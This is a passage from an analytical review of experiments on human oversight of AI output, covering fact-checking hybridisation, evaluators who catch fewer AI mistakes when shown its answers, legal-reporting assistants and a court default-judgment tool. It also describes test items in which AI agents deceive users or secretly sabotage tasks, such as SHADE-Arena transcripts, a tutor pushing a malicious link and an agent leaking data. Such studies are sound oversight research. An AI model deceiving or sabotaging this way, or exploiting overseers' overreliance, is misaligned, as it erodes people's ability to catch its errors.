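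The AI was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team had trained on human-written demonstrations. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, quoted evidence word for word, explained what the evidence showed about each claim and gave a verdict on the whole sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded attempts that failed a format check and took the majority verdict from the remaining 33 or so. The AI's confidence was the share of these attempts that gave the majority verdict. For example, if the verdict was "accurate" in 20 of 33 attempts, its confidence was 61%.

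### The gain from hybridisation, step by step

On the full set, the AI was more accurate than the majority vote of unassisted evaluators. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, the majority vote was significantly more accurate. The figures in the first row of the table follow from the other two rows.

| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI right | Majority of unassisted people right |
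|---|---|---|---|
| Above 62% | 1,638 | about 92% | about 82% |
| 62% or less | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

The AI judged about 1,513 of the 1,638 easier sentences correctly. On the 280 hard ones, it judged about 169 correctly, and the human majority about 200. Combining the AI's verdicts on the easier sentences with the human majority's on the hard ones gives 1,513 + 200 = 1,713 correct verdicts (89.3%), compared with 1,682 for the AI alone.

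The gain from hybridisation is the share of items that people take over, multiplied by how much more accurate they are than the AI on those items. Here that is 14.6% × 10.8 points, or about 1.6 points. The gain is small because the AI handed over so few sentences. Even if people had judged all 280 correctly, overall accuracy would have reached only 93.5%. But people checked only about 15% of the sentences, and wrong verdicts fell by about an eighth.

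The method works only if the AI is less confident when it is likely to be wrong, and if the sentences that are hard for the AI are not as hard for people. Both conditions held here. The AI's accuracy was 32 points lower on the harder sentences than on the easier ones, while the human majority's was about 11 points lower. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of tasks in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* and found that hybridisation added only 0.4 points to the AI's score.

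Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold because it gave one of the best results on these 1,918 sentences, and then reported the gain on the same sentences. This tends to exaggerate the gain, because some of the advantage at the best threshold will be luck. They acknowledge the problem, but it is probably not severe, since hybridisation beat the AI alone across a range of thresholds below 74%.

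The human lead on the 280 sentences may also be overstated if ordinary evaluators share some of the mistakes of the trained raters who produced the answer key.

### Ten conditions on the hard sentences

In a second wave of experiments, Jain and colleagues tested whether assistance could increase the human lead. This was an unusual test, because the assisting AI was less accurate than the people it was meant to help. Each participant worked in only one of ten conditions. One group had no assistance, and the other nine saw different parts of what the AI had produced:

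- One group saw only the AI's search results.
- Another saw the search results and the quotations that the AI had selected as evidence.
- Six groups saw different combinations of the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence.
- The last group saw a form of debate, with one complete AI answer arguing that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate.

The researchers warned participants that the AI could be wrong. They scored participants individually because each sentence received too few votes for a useful majority verdict.

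Without assistance, individuals were right on 67.3% of the 280 hard sentences. (One caption in the paper gives 69.3%, but 67.3% fits the main text and the separate scores for right and wrong AI verdicts.) Search results and evidence raised accuracy to 73.3%, the only statistically significant improvement. Accuracy was 68.7% with search results alone and 64.9% with debate, neither significantly different from no assistance. The six groups that saw reasoning, verdicts or confidence did slightly better than the unassisted group, but these differences were not significant either.

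The averages combine large effects in opposite directions. The next table separates the sentences the AI judged correctly from those it judged incorrectly, whether or not participants saw its verdict.

| What participants saw | All hard sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
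| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is an estimate from the other two figures in its row. Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 16 when the AI was wrong. Because the AI was right on 60.5% of these sentences, the two effects nearly cancelled out, for a net gain of 2.5 points. Evidence helped less than reasoning and verdicts when the AI was right, but did no measurable harm when the AI was wrong.

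Even when the AI's verdict is wrong, some of the evidence behind it may be useful. The AI might misread a relevant quotation, and a person who sees only the quotation can still draw the right conclusion. A person who also reads a confident explanation of the wrong conclusion has to resist it. Overreliance was statistically significant in the three conditions that combined the verdict with confidence, reasoning or both. It was not significant when participants saw only the verdict, though they were slightly less accurate on sentences the AI misjudged than they were without assistance.

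### When would verdicts be the better choice?

The AI was wrong on nearly 40% of the hard sentences, and an AI that is right more often would make verdicts more useful. The table allows a rough calculation. Suppose that the AI is right on a share p of the items, and that people respond to right and wrong verdicts as they did in this experiment. Their expected accuracy is then:

- with evidence, 79.3p + 64.0(1 − p)
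- with evidence, reasoning and verdicts, 86p + 45(1 − p)

Showing evidence gives higher accuracy than showing verdicts until p reaches about 74%. Above about 76%, the AI alone is more accurate than a person with either form of assistance. Showing verdicts to a single evaluator is therefore the best choice only in the narrow range between these two values. The exact percentages matter little, because people would probably respond somewhat differently to a more reliable AI, and a majority vote would be more accurate than an individual. But the calculation shows that hybridisation and assistance need to be designed together, because verdicts help most on items that hybridisation would leave to the AI anyway.

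### How strong is the case for evidence?

The improvement from evidence had a p-value of 0.023, which would normally count as significant. But Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of assistance with the same unassisted group and did not correct for making multiple comparisons. If none of the nine had any effect, and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value this low would be about 19% (1 − 0.977⁹). Evidence was significantly better than only two of the other eight kinds of assistance, debate and the combination of verdict and confidence. The harm from showing reasoning and verdicts when the AI was wrong is much better established, with a p-value below 0.001.

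The team repeated three of the conditions with a bonus that doubled participants' hourly pay if they got at least 80% right. With the bonus, accuracy was 68.9% without assistance and 72.4% with search results and evidence, so the gain from evidence fell to 3.5 points and was no longer significant. The bonus did not stop people from following wrong verdicts when they saw the AI's reasoning. Unassisted people did better with the bonus on the sentences that the AI got wrong (67.1% compared with 61.4%), but the difference was barely significant.

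Assistance did not save time in any condition. Participants took longest when they saw only search results, and evidence also slowed them down considerably, perhaps because they followed more of the links. Some of the benefit of evidence may therefore come from people spending more time on each sentence. The experiment didn't test whether unassisted people would improve as much if they spent the same amount of time.

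Debate performed poorly, but the version tested was weak. The AI had no training in arguing both sides, the two sides did not answer each other, and participants had to read about twice as much text as in the next longest condition. The debate neither helped participants when the AI's verdict was right nor hurt them when the verdict was wrong, so they may have ignored the debate.

Other studies also suggest that showing people evidence is safer than showing them an explanation. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 online workers check claims using either a search system or a language model's explanations. The workers relied too much on explanations that were wrong, and Si and colleagues conclude that explanations may not reliably replace reading the retrieved passages.

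In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), participants checked details, such as a study's location or main finding, that an AI had extracted from three articles about endangered animals. About 30% of the details were wrong. The researchers had the AI produce these plausible wrong answers because its original answers were all right. Participants saw the full article, the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, or a language model's explanation of the answer.

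People who saw the three paragraphs judged about as accurately as those who had the full article, and worked faster. Explanations also saved time, but people who read them accepted more answers and detected fewer errors. Irons and colleagues suggest that the full article may still be best for complex answers.

The test put explanations at a disadvantage because the researchers had instructed the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead. Explanations from a model that chose its own answers would presumably mislead people less often. The time saved also contrasts with the results of Jain and colleagues, whose participants took longer with assistance. Irons and colleagues compared a short extract with a whole document, whereas Jain and colleagues added material to a task that people could already do with a web search.

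People seem to prefer evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 online workers decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a claim or do more research. The workers most often named the evidence as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong. They opened it less often when they also had a written explanation. But every group could see the evidence, so the experiment couldn't measure how much the evidence improved their decisions.

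The 2026 meta-analysis found that people gained more from AI in experiments where the AI explained itself. This is compatible with the studies above if the AI was usually right in those experiments, because explanations that make people follow the AI more often would then raise average accuracy, even if people miss more of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues also caution that such differences between experiments don't establish what caused them.

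### What practice did

In a third wave, Jain and colleagues had people rate all 1,918 sentences again, under four conditions. Participants had no assistance in the first condition, search results and evidence in the second, and the AI's reasoning and verdicts as well in the third. In the fourth, they also saw the AI's confidence, which gave them everything the AI had produced. Anyone in the pool could take part, including people from the earlier waves, and could join more than one condition.

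In the last wave, unassisted individuals were right on 82.7% of the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the 280 hard sentences they were right on 74.1%, up from 67.3% in the second wave. That 6.8-point increase is slightly larger than the 6 points that evidence, the best form of assistance, had added in the second wave. Evaluators in the last wave therefore did as well without assistance as the earlier group had done with evidence.

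Evidence no longer improved participants' accuracy on the hard sentences. Those who saw all of the AI's output were right 70.0% of the time, significantly less than the 74.1% for those without assistance. Those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts but not its confidence did not differ significantly from the unassisted group.

Practice may not explain the whole improvement. Better or more motivated evaluators may have been more likely to return, and some had gained experience on other teams' fact-checking tasks. Because all three waves used the same test set, returning participants may also have seen some sentences again, perhaps after seeing the AI's evidence about them. Evaluators in the unassisted group could then have benefited from assistance they received weeks earlier.

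Whatever the cause, the gain from assistance depended on how good the evaluators already were. Evaluators who can find and assess sources well gain little from a list of quotations, and a wrong AI verdict can still mislead them. The 2024 meta-analysis found that human-AI combinations did best when the person was better than the AI, but in the last wave, people were further ahead of the AI on the hard sentences than before, and assistance helped them less.

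Experiments on assistance often use people who are new to the task, so they may overstate the long-term benefit to an organisation whose experienced evaluators check AI output every day. To test this, researchers would have to follow the same people over time, with and without assistance, and give them new items each time.

### Testing the 91.3% headline

Jain and colleagues report their highest score, 91.3%, for hybridisation with evidence-assisted evaluators. This looks like a gain of two points over hybridisation with unassisted evaluators (89.3%) and 3.6 points over the AI alone. The second wave had produced too few votes per sentence for majority verdicts, so the team collected more in a further experiment with evidence. The assisted majority was right on 84.5% of the hard sentences, compared with 71.3% for the unassisted majority in the first wave.

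But the team opened this experiment to everyone who had taken part before, while the 89.3% comes from the first wave, when the evaluators were new to the task. The two-point difference therefore combines the effects of evidence and experience, and Jain and colleagues suggest that practice may be one reason for the high score.

The last wave allows a fairer comparison because the team used the same rules and the same number of votes per sentence in the assisted and unassisted conditions. The table shows the total accuracy of hybridisation at the 62% threshold, using majority votes.

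| Who judged the 280 hard sentences | When | Total accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone, no people | | 87.7% |
| Unassisted people | First wave | 89.3% |
| People with evidence | Further experiment, open to earlier participants | 91.3% |
| Unassisted people | Last wave | 90.3% |
| People with evidence | Last wave | 90.5% |
| People with evidence, reasoning and verdicts | Last wave | 89.3% |
| People with all of these and the AI's confidence | Last wave | 88.9% |

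In the last wave, evidence added 0.2 points, or about four sentences out of 1,918. Unassisted people in the last wave scored a full point higher than unassisted people in the first. Choosing the best threshold for each condition hardly changes the comparison, with 90.4% for unassisted people and 90.7% for those with evidence.

The two results with evidence, 90.5% and 91.3%, differ by 0.8 points. The last wave had only 3.6 votes per sentence on average, and a majority of fewer voters is usually less accurate. Different people also took part, and with 280 sentences, some of the gap could be due to chance. If the difference in votes explains most of the gap, unassisted people might also have scored above 90.3% with more votes.

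The result for hybridisation itself is firmer. With unassisted evaluators, it beat the AI alone by 1.6 points in the first wave and by 2.6 in the last. The second figure comes from new votes and a threshold the team had already chosen, but the same sentences and AI verdicts. When people judged every sentence, they did not surpass the AI's 87.7%, even with assistance. People improved on the AI only when its confidence determined which sentences they judged.

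## 2026: Do assisted evaluators still catch the AI's own mistakes?

In the DeepMind fact-checking study, seeing the AI's reasoning and verdicts made people more accurate where the AI was right and less accurate where it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. In 2026, Xu and colleagues and then Shi and colleagues looked for the same pattern on a wider range of tasks, some close to the real work of overseeing AI agents. Rishub Jain, first author of the fact-checking study, led both projects, so the three studies are not fully independent.

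### Why an average can mislead

In these experiments, people and an AI answer the same questions, and the mistakes to catch are the AI's wrong answers. People add nothing to the result by agreeing with a correct answer, but they may be the only safeguard against a wrong one. Assistance that leads people to copy the AI raises their scores on the questions it gets right, so their average score can rise while they catch fewer of its mistakes. People who copied every answer would be as accurate as the AI but would catch none of its mistakes.

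Shi and colleagues use five measures to separate these effects. Let A be 1 when the AI answers an item correctly and 0 when it doesn't, and define H the same way for the human's answer.

- The opportunity, Ω = Pr(H = 1, A = 0), is the share of items on which only the human answer is right.
- The risk, R = Pr(H = 0, A = 1), is the share on which only the AI is right.
- The ceiling, O = Pr(A = 1) + Ω, is the accuracy of a perfect chooser, who picks the right answer whenever either the person or the AI has it.
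- q₀ = Pr(H = 1 | A = 0) is human accuracy on the items the AI gets wrong.
- q₁ = Pr(H = 1 | A = 1) is human accuracy on the items the AI gets right.

In their experiment, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3% of the items, and the most common answer among three unassisted people was right on 62.5%. The people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the items, while Sonnet was right and the people wrong on 15.5%. Someone who chose the correct answer whenever either had it would therefore score 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%. The 12.7% also follows from q₀, since Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of the items and people answered 36.7% of those correctly (0.347 × 0.367 = 0.127).

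The ceiling also counts lucky guesses, so a high ceiling doesn't show that people know things the AI doesn't. About half of the items had only two possible answers. In one dataset, evaluators had to say which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. On the test items from that dataset, Sonnet was right 53.4% of the time, while people were right 46.1% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The ceiling was still 70.4%. Someone flipping a coin would be right on half of Sonnet's errors, which would give a ceiling of 76.7%.

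The same caution applies to the team's finding that pairing Sonnet with people gave a ceiling of 79.1% on the test items, compared with 74.9% for pairing it with Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Shi and colleagues conclude that human judgments complement a model better than another model's answers do. They may be right, but random mistakes also overlap less with a model's errors than another model's mistakes do.

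### Choosing between the person and the AI

No real chooser comes close to the ceiling. Xu and colleagues collected 1,886 questions from nine datasets, covering facts, graduate-level science, puzzles, long stories and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and the team took its most common answer as its verdict. The team also collected answers from 420 people recruited on Prolific, who worked without the team's assistance but could search the web and consult other AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI alone.

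The team left out one dataset because GPT-5-mini got 98.3% of it right. On the 952 test questions from the other eight, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the human majority answer 49.9%. The human majority was right and the AI wrong on 85 questions (8.9%), so choosing perfectly between the two answers would have scored 77.8%. Hybridisation, which takes the human answer when the AI is unsure, scored 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points, or about four questions, over the AI alone.

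Hybridisation did so little because the AI's confidence was a poor guide to which questions people could help with. The procedure sent people only 9 of the 85 questions that they had answered correctly and GPT-5-mini had not. GPT-5-mini's average confidence was 65% on those 85 questions and 77% on the ones that only it got right, so no threshold separates the two groups well. Even the best threshold, chosen with hindsight, would have reached only 69.5%. On the three deception datasets, the AI's confidence did not predict whether it was right. The experiment was also too small to measure such a slight gain. Xu and colleagues estimated that it had a 5.4% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.4 points.

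Xu and colleagues had noticed that people and the AI were good at different things. People did well on facts they could check with one search, and they recognised social manipulation, such as a chatbot coaxing someone to reveal a researcher's email address. The AI did better when it had to combine several facts or spot a suspicious link. Shi and colleagues wrote rules based on these observations and had a language model use them to assign each question to a person or the AI. On average, this method scored about one point lower than the AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

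Their other methods used the confidence of the AI, the person or both. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of assistance, these methods averaged 0.3 points below the better of the person and the AI. Even that average overstates how well hybridisation works, because for each combination the researchers chose the rule that did best on the test items. Some pairings did gain. For example, Sonnet combined with unassisted people scored 68.0% on the test items, which was 11 points below the ceiling but one point above Sonnet alone, a statistically significant difference.

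### Showing people the AI's likeliest answers

If a chooser can't find the questions that people get right, another option is to help people answer more of the questions they receive correctly. Xu and colleagues tried this on the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, including 122 in the test set. A new group of 46 people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation.

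With assistance, individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, a negligible lead over the AI's own 37.7%. By majority vote, unassisted people answered 43 of the 122 questions correctly and assisted people 47, compared with 46 for the AI. The larger gain among individuals suggests that assistance and voting provide some of the same benefit.

| | Questions | Unassisted | With two AI answers | Gain in points (95% interval) |
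|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's own answer right | 46 | 43.5% | 60.9% | 17.4 (5.8 to 29.0) |
| AI's own answer wrong | 76 | 19.3% | 24.6% | 5.3 (−2.2 to 12.7) |

About two-thirds of the overall gain came from questions that the AI had answered correctly. Where the AI was wrong, the gain was not statistically significant. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign of overreliance, and people's choices partly support that reading. When the AI's answer was wrong, people adopted an AI suggestion 61% of the time. They were right in 22.0% of those cases (presumably when they had picked the AI's other suggestion), compared with 28.9% of the cases where they rejected the AI's suggestions.

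But the evidence for a difference between the two rows is weaker than it looks. The gains differ by 12 points, which is only about 1.7 standard errors. The intervals also appear to treat three people's answers to the same question as independent, which would understate the uncertainty. People did not get worse where the AI was wrong, so the two suggestions may have helped a little with the AI's mistakes too.

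### Splitting the task into parts

Xu and colleagues also tried requiring people to answer only the parts of a question that the AI was unsure about. GPT-5-mini split each question into subtasks, nine on average, and answered each with a confidence score. Fifty-nine people had to answer the subtasks where its confidence was below 80% and could correct its answers to the others. The model then combined the subtask answers into a final answer. The table compares the accuracy of the final answers with that of the majority of unassisted people and of the AI alone.

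| Dataset | Questions | Unassisted people | Question split up | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (facts to look up) | 20 | 45.0% | 55.0% | 30.0% |
| QuALITY (long stories) | 16 | 37.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) | 11 | 0% | 18.2% | 0% |
| BIG-Bench (puzzles) | 46 | 28.3% | 26.1% | 26.1% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 12 | 50.0% | 8.3% | 33.3% |
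| Hidden Agenda (deception) | 7 | 57.1% | 0% | 85.7% |
| SHADE-Arena (deception) | 6 | 16.7% | 0% | 83.3% |
| Web of Lies (deception) | 4 | 100% | 0% | 75.0% |
| All | 122 | 35.2% | 29.5% | 37.7% |

The paper's introduction describes the deception result as a gain of zero, but the detailed results show that all 17 final answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini had split the topic of each conversation into subtasks and left out the question to be answered. In one transcript, an AI tutor was trying to get a user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini produced ten subtasks about gardening, including weeds, ground cover and how to keep cats away, and none covered whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. Guessing would have got about half of the 17 right, so the final answers probably did not address the question. The method failed, so the result is little evidence of how well people can spot deception.

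On the other 105 questions, splitting made almost no difference overall, with 36 right compared with 34 for unassisted people. It seems to have worked best on look-up questions, where people handled nearly half of the subtasks and each was a separate search, but the 10-point gain there amounts to only two questions. On the stories, people had to answer only 0.5% of the subtasks and the result matched the AI's own score, so the gain came from the AI.

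The steep fall on graduate-level science is also partly uncertain, because the correct answer was always the first option. People chose the first option 38% of the time in that dataset and 21% elsewhere, which may have inflated the unassisted score.

### A larger test of both methods

Shi and colleagues revised the two methods and tested them on 3,957 items from eight datasets. They recruited 416 evaluators, again from Prolific, and collected three answers per item in each condition. In one condition, Sonnet supplied up to three candidate answers with a short reason for each. The researchers showed these in random order and hid the model's confidence so that people would not default to the first or highest-confidence answer. In the other, Gemini split the task into parts, filled in those where its confidence was high and left the rest to the person. This time the model had to explain how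 each part related to the overall question.

Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% without assistance to 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with the task split up. The results look very different when the items are separated by whether the AI got them right. The table compares each kind of assistance with the model that provided it. The figures for the items that the AI got right, and the assisted figures in the last three rows, are derived from the other results.

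| | Unassisted, against Sonnet | Candidate answers, against Sonnet | Unassisted, against Gemini | Task split up, against Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human accuracy | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Where the AI was right (q₁) | 76.3% | 83.6% | 77.6% | 89.1% |
| Where the AI was wrong (q₀) | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Only the people right (Ω) | 12.7% | 7.1% | 13.2% | 8.0% |
| Only the AI right (R) | 15.5% | 10.7% | 14.2% | 6.9% |
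| Ceiling for a perfect chooser | 78.0% | 72.4% | 76.6% | 71.4% |

With either kind of assistance, people corrected about 40% fewer of the AI's mistakes. They also made fewer mistakes of their own where the AI was right, so average accuracy hardly changed. Unassisted people's answers were more useful for combining with the AI's, because the highest accuracy the combination could reach was about five points higher. The drop in corrections also appears in individual answers and when every dataset has equal weight, so it doesn't depend on the voting rule or on one large dataset.

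People who worked with the task split up did slightly better than Gemini alone, which scored 63.4%. On the test items, their 1.6-point lead was statistically significant. They also beat unassisted people, so this counts as complementarity. But Sonnet alone did slightly better than they did, scoring 67.0% on the test items.

One conversation from the experiment shows how candidate answers can mislead evaluators. A user asked a chatbot about "my demographic trend" for eating disorders, and the chatbot's reply assumed the user was male. When asked directly about the user's gender, the chatbot said it had no information about it. The answer key listed this as deceptive, and all three unassisted evaluators agreed. Sonnet assigned a 95% probability to "not deceptive", which the evaluators did not see, and wrote a firm argument for that answer but only a tentative one for the correct answer. Two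 of the three assisted evaluators chose the wrong answer.

This was common. When Sonnet's favourite was wrong, people who chose one of the listed candidates picked the right one only 11% of the time in the deception dataset that included this conversation, and 16% of the time on the question of which reply a user had preferred. Sonnet's preference still came through even though its ranking was hidden, probably in the reasons it gave. Some of these items would also have misled people working alone, so the wording doesn't explain all of the errors.

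Splitting up the task had a similar weakness. On questions about cultural customs, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts, and in 86.5% of sessions it left nothing blank. So people mostly reviewed the AI's answers, although the method was meant to have them supply what the AI lacked.

### Where assistance helped and where it hurt

The next table breaks down accuracy on the 3,163 test items, in percent.

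| Task | Unassisted | Candidate answers | Task split up | Sonnet alone | Gemini alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural customs, true or false | 71.0 | 71.6 | 72.8 | 72.8 | 67.0 |
| Which of two replies a user preferred | 46.1 | 50.2 | 44.7 | 53.4 | 48.8 |
| Should a household robot carry out a task? | 84.7 | 82.6 | 84.1 | 78.3 | 83.6 |
| Is an AI's message deceptive? | 46.9 | 42.0 | 48.0 | 46.6 | 42.6 |
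| Reasoning puzzles | 39.9 | 41.6 | 48.3 | 49.2 | 47.1 |
| Facts to look up | 80.4 | 53.3 | 76.7 | 81.2 | 89.2 |
| When law or medicine treats groups differently | 37.9 | 69.0 | 72.4 | 84.5 | 72.4 |
| Is an AI agent behaving suspiciously? | about 61 | 66.0 | 71.7 | 68.9 | 71.7 |

Assistance added more than 30 points on the law and medicine questions, where both models far outperformed unassisted people. As in the earlier meta-analysis by Vaccaro and her co-authors, people gained most where the AI alone would have done at least as well.

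The worst result was on questions that required looking up facts. The models could search the web when they answered these questions themselves but not when they assisted people. Their candidate answers, given from memory, seem to have replaced searches that people would otherwise have made. Without these 300 questions, candidate answers would have raised overall accuracy by about 1.3 points instead of lowering it by 0.8. But the questions can't explain most of the loss of corrections. Sonnet made only about 56 of its roughly 1,370 errors on them, so they account for at most 4 of the 16 points by which q₀ fell.

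Some of the lost corrections may have been lucky guesses. A person guessing between two answers would catch half of the AI's mistakes by chance. If they follow the AI instead, they no longer catch those mistakes, even though they know as much as before. On the task about deceptive messages, for example, unassisted people did no better than chance.

The household robot is a clearer case because unassisted people judged those tasks well. They had to decide whether the robot should carry out a task or refuse it as unsafe. They wrongly approved 10.3% of detailed unsafe plans without assistance, 18.8% with candidate answers and 15.1% with the task split up. Their accuracy on safe plans improved, so they were approving more plans of both kinds. The models also tended to err toward approval, especially Sonnet. On one group of unsafe tasks, people correctly refused 48 that Sonnet would have accepted,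 while Sonnet refused only two that people would have accepted.

### How far the results can be trusted

The available records don't show whether Shi and colleagues assigned people to conditions at random, so assistance may not be the cause of these differences. This problem is most serious for the household robot, where only 11 people made all the unassisted judgments on 640 tasks, about 175 each. Another 21 people worked with candidate answers, and 43 worked with the task split up. A few unusually careful people could have raised the unassisted score. The 11 also had more practice than anyone in the assisted groups, and in the DeepMind study, returning evaluators did much better than newcomers.

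Each kind of assistance also came from a single model, so the experiment can't show whether a difference between the two is due to the method or the model. The researchers judged whether the AI was wrong by the answer it gave on its own. The advice people saw could differ from that answer, particularly where the model could search only when answering on its own. The evaluators, like Xu and colleagues' participants, were crowd workers, and experts might be better at resisting a poor suggestion.

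The answer keys have weaknesses too. Both teams used transcripts from SHADE-Arena, in which an AI agent does an assigned job while secretly trying to do something harmful. Xu and colleagues labelled a transcript as deceptive only if the agent had succeeded at the harmful part. Shi and colleagues found a transcript labelled as innocent in which the agent had leaked data. The assisting model had pointed out the leak, so people who followed its correct advice were marked wrong. When evaluators judged which reply a user had preferred, they did not see the earlier conversation, so disagreeing with the user was not necessarily a mistake.

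Shi and colleagues also describe two errors that nearly distorted their results. The unassisted condition included data from an earlier collection, so it had about seven answers per look-up question, while the assisted conditions had about three. The extra votes raised the unassisted score and made assistance look harmful. On the cultural questions, their software rejected 26% of the unassisted answers over formatting but almost none of the answers given when the task was split up. This difference accounted for most of the apparent advantage of splitting the task. They corrected both errors before reporting their results.

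### Weighing the options instead of recommending one

Another experiment suggests that the form of assistance matters a great deal when the AI is wrong. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) studied people reporting illegal posts on social media. European law lets users report such posts, but they have to say why the content is illegal, and few know the law well enough to do so.

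The researchers recruited people in Germany through Prolific and kept 450 of them. Each person read a feed of 12 invented posts, two of them illegal, and chose which provision of German criminal law the illegal ones broke. One group of 150 had a conventional assistant, which highlighted a single provision and explained the choice. Another 150 had an assistant that gave arguments for and against the candidate provisions without highlighting any. The remaining 150 had no AI help. For each person with an assistant, the researchers made the AI right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

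| | Recommendation with explanation | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Right provision when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Right provision when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median decision time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw arguments on both sides did 28 points better, with a 95% interval of roughly 17 to 39 points. When it was right, they did 4.7 points worse, a difference that could be due to chance. If both figures are accurate, showing arguments on both sides leads to better decisions when the AI is right less than about 86% of the time. But if the AI is right more than about 80% of the time, always accepting its choice would be more accurate than either group.

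The advantage was largest for plausible errors, where the AI favoured a provision close to the right one. It was much smaller when the AI favoured an irrelevant provision, such as a law on private photographs for a post inciting hatred, because people with the conventional assistant also rejected most of those suggestions. This pattern is encouraging because overseers most need help with plausible errors.

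The comparison was not entirely even, because the error was less conspicuous in the assistant that weighed the options. The researchers built the same wrong provision into both assistants. One highlighted it as a recommendation, while the other only gave it stronger arguments than the other provisions, many of which had weak or placeholder arguments. The two illegal posts were also variants of the same case, so someone who received correct advice on the first could remember the right provision when the AI was wrong about the second. That would help both groups, but it means 74% may be too high for a mistake on an unfamiliar case.

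The experiment can't show how often people would wrongly report a lawful post, because Sekwenz and colleagues excluded participants who reported harmless ones. Choosing the right law did not improve people's written reasons. When the AI had favoured an overly broad provision, most people in both groups still chose a severe penalty, such as removing the post or suspending the account.

It is also unknown whether either assistant was better than none, because Sekwenz and colleagues do not report how often the unassisted group chose the right provision. They did compare the quality of the written reasons across all three groups. Weighing the options clearly did less harm than a wrong recommendation, but it may still have been worse than no assistance. The candidate answers that Shi and colleagues tested also offered alternatives with reasons, and people using them caught fewer of the AI's mistakes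 than people working alone.

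## From 2025: Court files, agents' action records and research papers

Most of the experiments described so far used short material, such as a sentence, a summary or a small program. More recent ones have used court files, records of an AI agent's actions on the web, and teaching videos. With long material, people spend much of their time looking for the relevant passage, so an AI that searches quickly can help more. Some of the recent experiments also recruited people with relevant training.

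### Debt cases in a Los Angeles court

If a person does not respond to a lawsuit over a debt, the court can rule for the other side by default. Only 6% of defendants in Los Angeles debt cases respond, so court staff are usually the only people who check the claim. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County receive as many as 30,000 requests for default judgments a year, and the court's research attorneys spend about four minutes on each.

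*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. It found that 4% had a defect that should have prevented the judgment, 10% had an inconsistency that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had an error that the creditor should have corrected first.

The team, based mainly at Stanford, then built an assistant using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. For each legal requirement, the assistant finds the relevant pages, picks out quotations and tables, and confirms that they appear in the file. It then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and explains why, with links to the highlighted passages.

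The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student received 12 cases averaging about 55 pages and had up to ten minutes per case. They checked seven requirements, including whether the last payment fell within the four-year limit for suing and whether the papers proved who now owned the debt. The answer key was the majority verdict of three trained law students who had judged each case independently.

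With the assistant, average accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, a relative gain of 6.0%, and students took 25.9% less time. That works out to about 37 seconds per requirement instead of 49, or 4.3 minutes instead of 5.8 for all seven.

The gains were largest where students had to search several pages for a particular fact. Errors fell by 62% for the balance at the time the original lender wrote off the debt, 48% for the debtor's address and 47% for the date of last payment. Students also checked these three requirements 30 to 34% faster. Error reductions on the other four requirements were not statistically significant. Students saved only 7% of their time when checking for a copy of the credit agreement or a monthly statement, which they could find in one known place.

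Accuracy is a poor guide to error detection here because defects were rare. Only 89 of the 1,428 requirement judgments concerned a defect, so a student who approved everything would have scored 93.8%, about the same as the assisted students. The published rates for each requirement make it possible to work out how many defects students caught and how many false alarms they raised:

| | Unassisted | With the assistant |
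|---|---|---|
| Defects caught, of 89 | 67 | 75 |
| Sound requirements wrongly rejected, of 1,339 | 145 | 77 |
| Detection rate | 75% | 84% |
| False alarm rate | 10.8% | 5.8% |
| Accuracy | 88.3% | 93.6% |

The evidence that the assistant makes people more accurate is much stronger than the evidence that it helps them find more defects. Students became better at telling defective requirements from sound ones, with sensitivity (d′) rising from about 1.9 to 2.6, but nearly 90% of the reduction in errors came from fewer false alarms. The nine-point gain in detection was only about 1.5 standard errors, and six of the eight extra defects found involved a single requirement, that the creditor must not request more than the original complaint did.

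That matters because the court's problem is missed defects. In a sample of 92 requests, Worledge and colleagues found six with defects serious enough for rejection, and the court had rejected none of them. The students were much more willing to reject requests than the court was, so a tool that mainly reduced the students' false alarms could have a different effect on court staff.

### Did the students beat the assistant?

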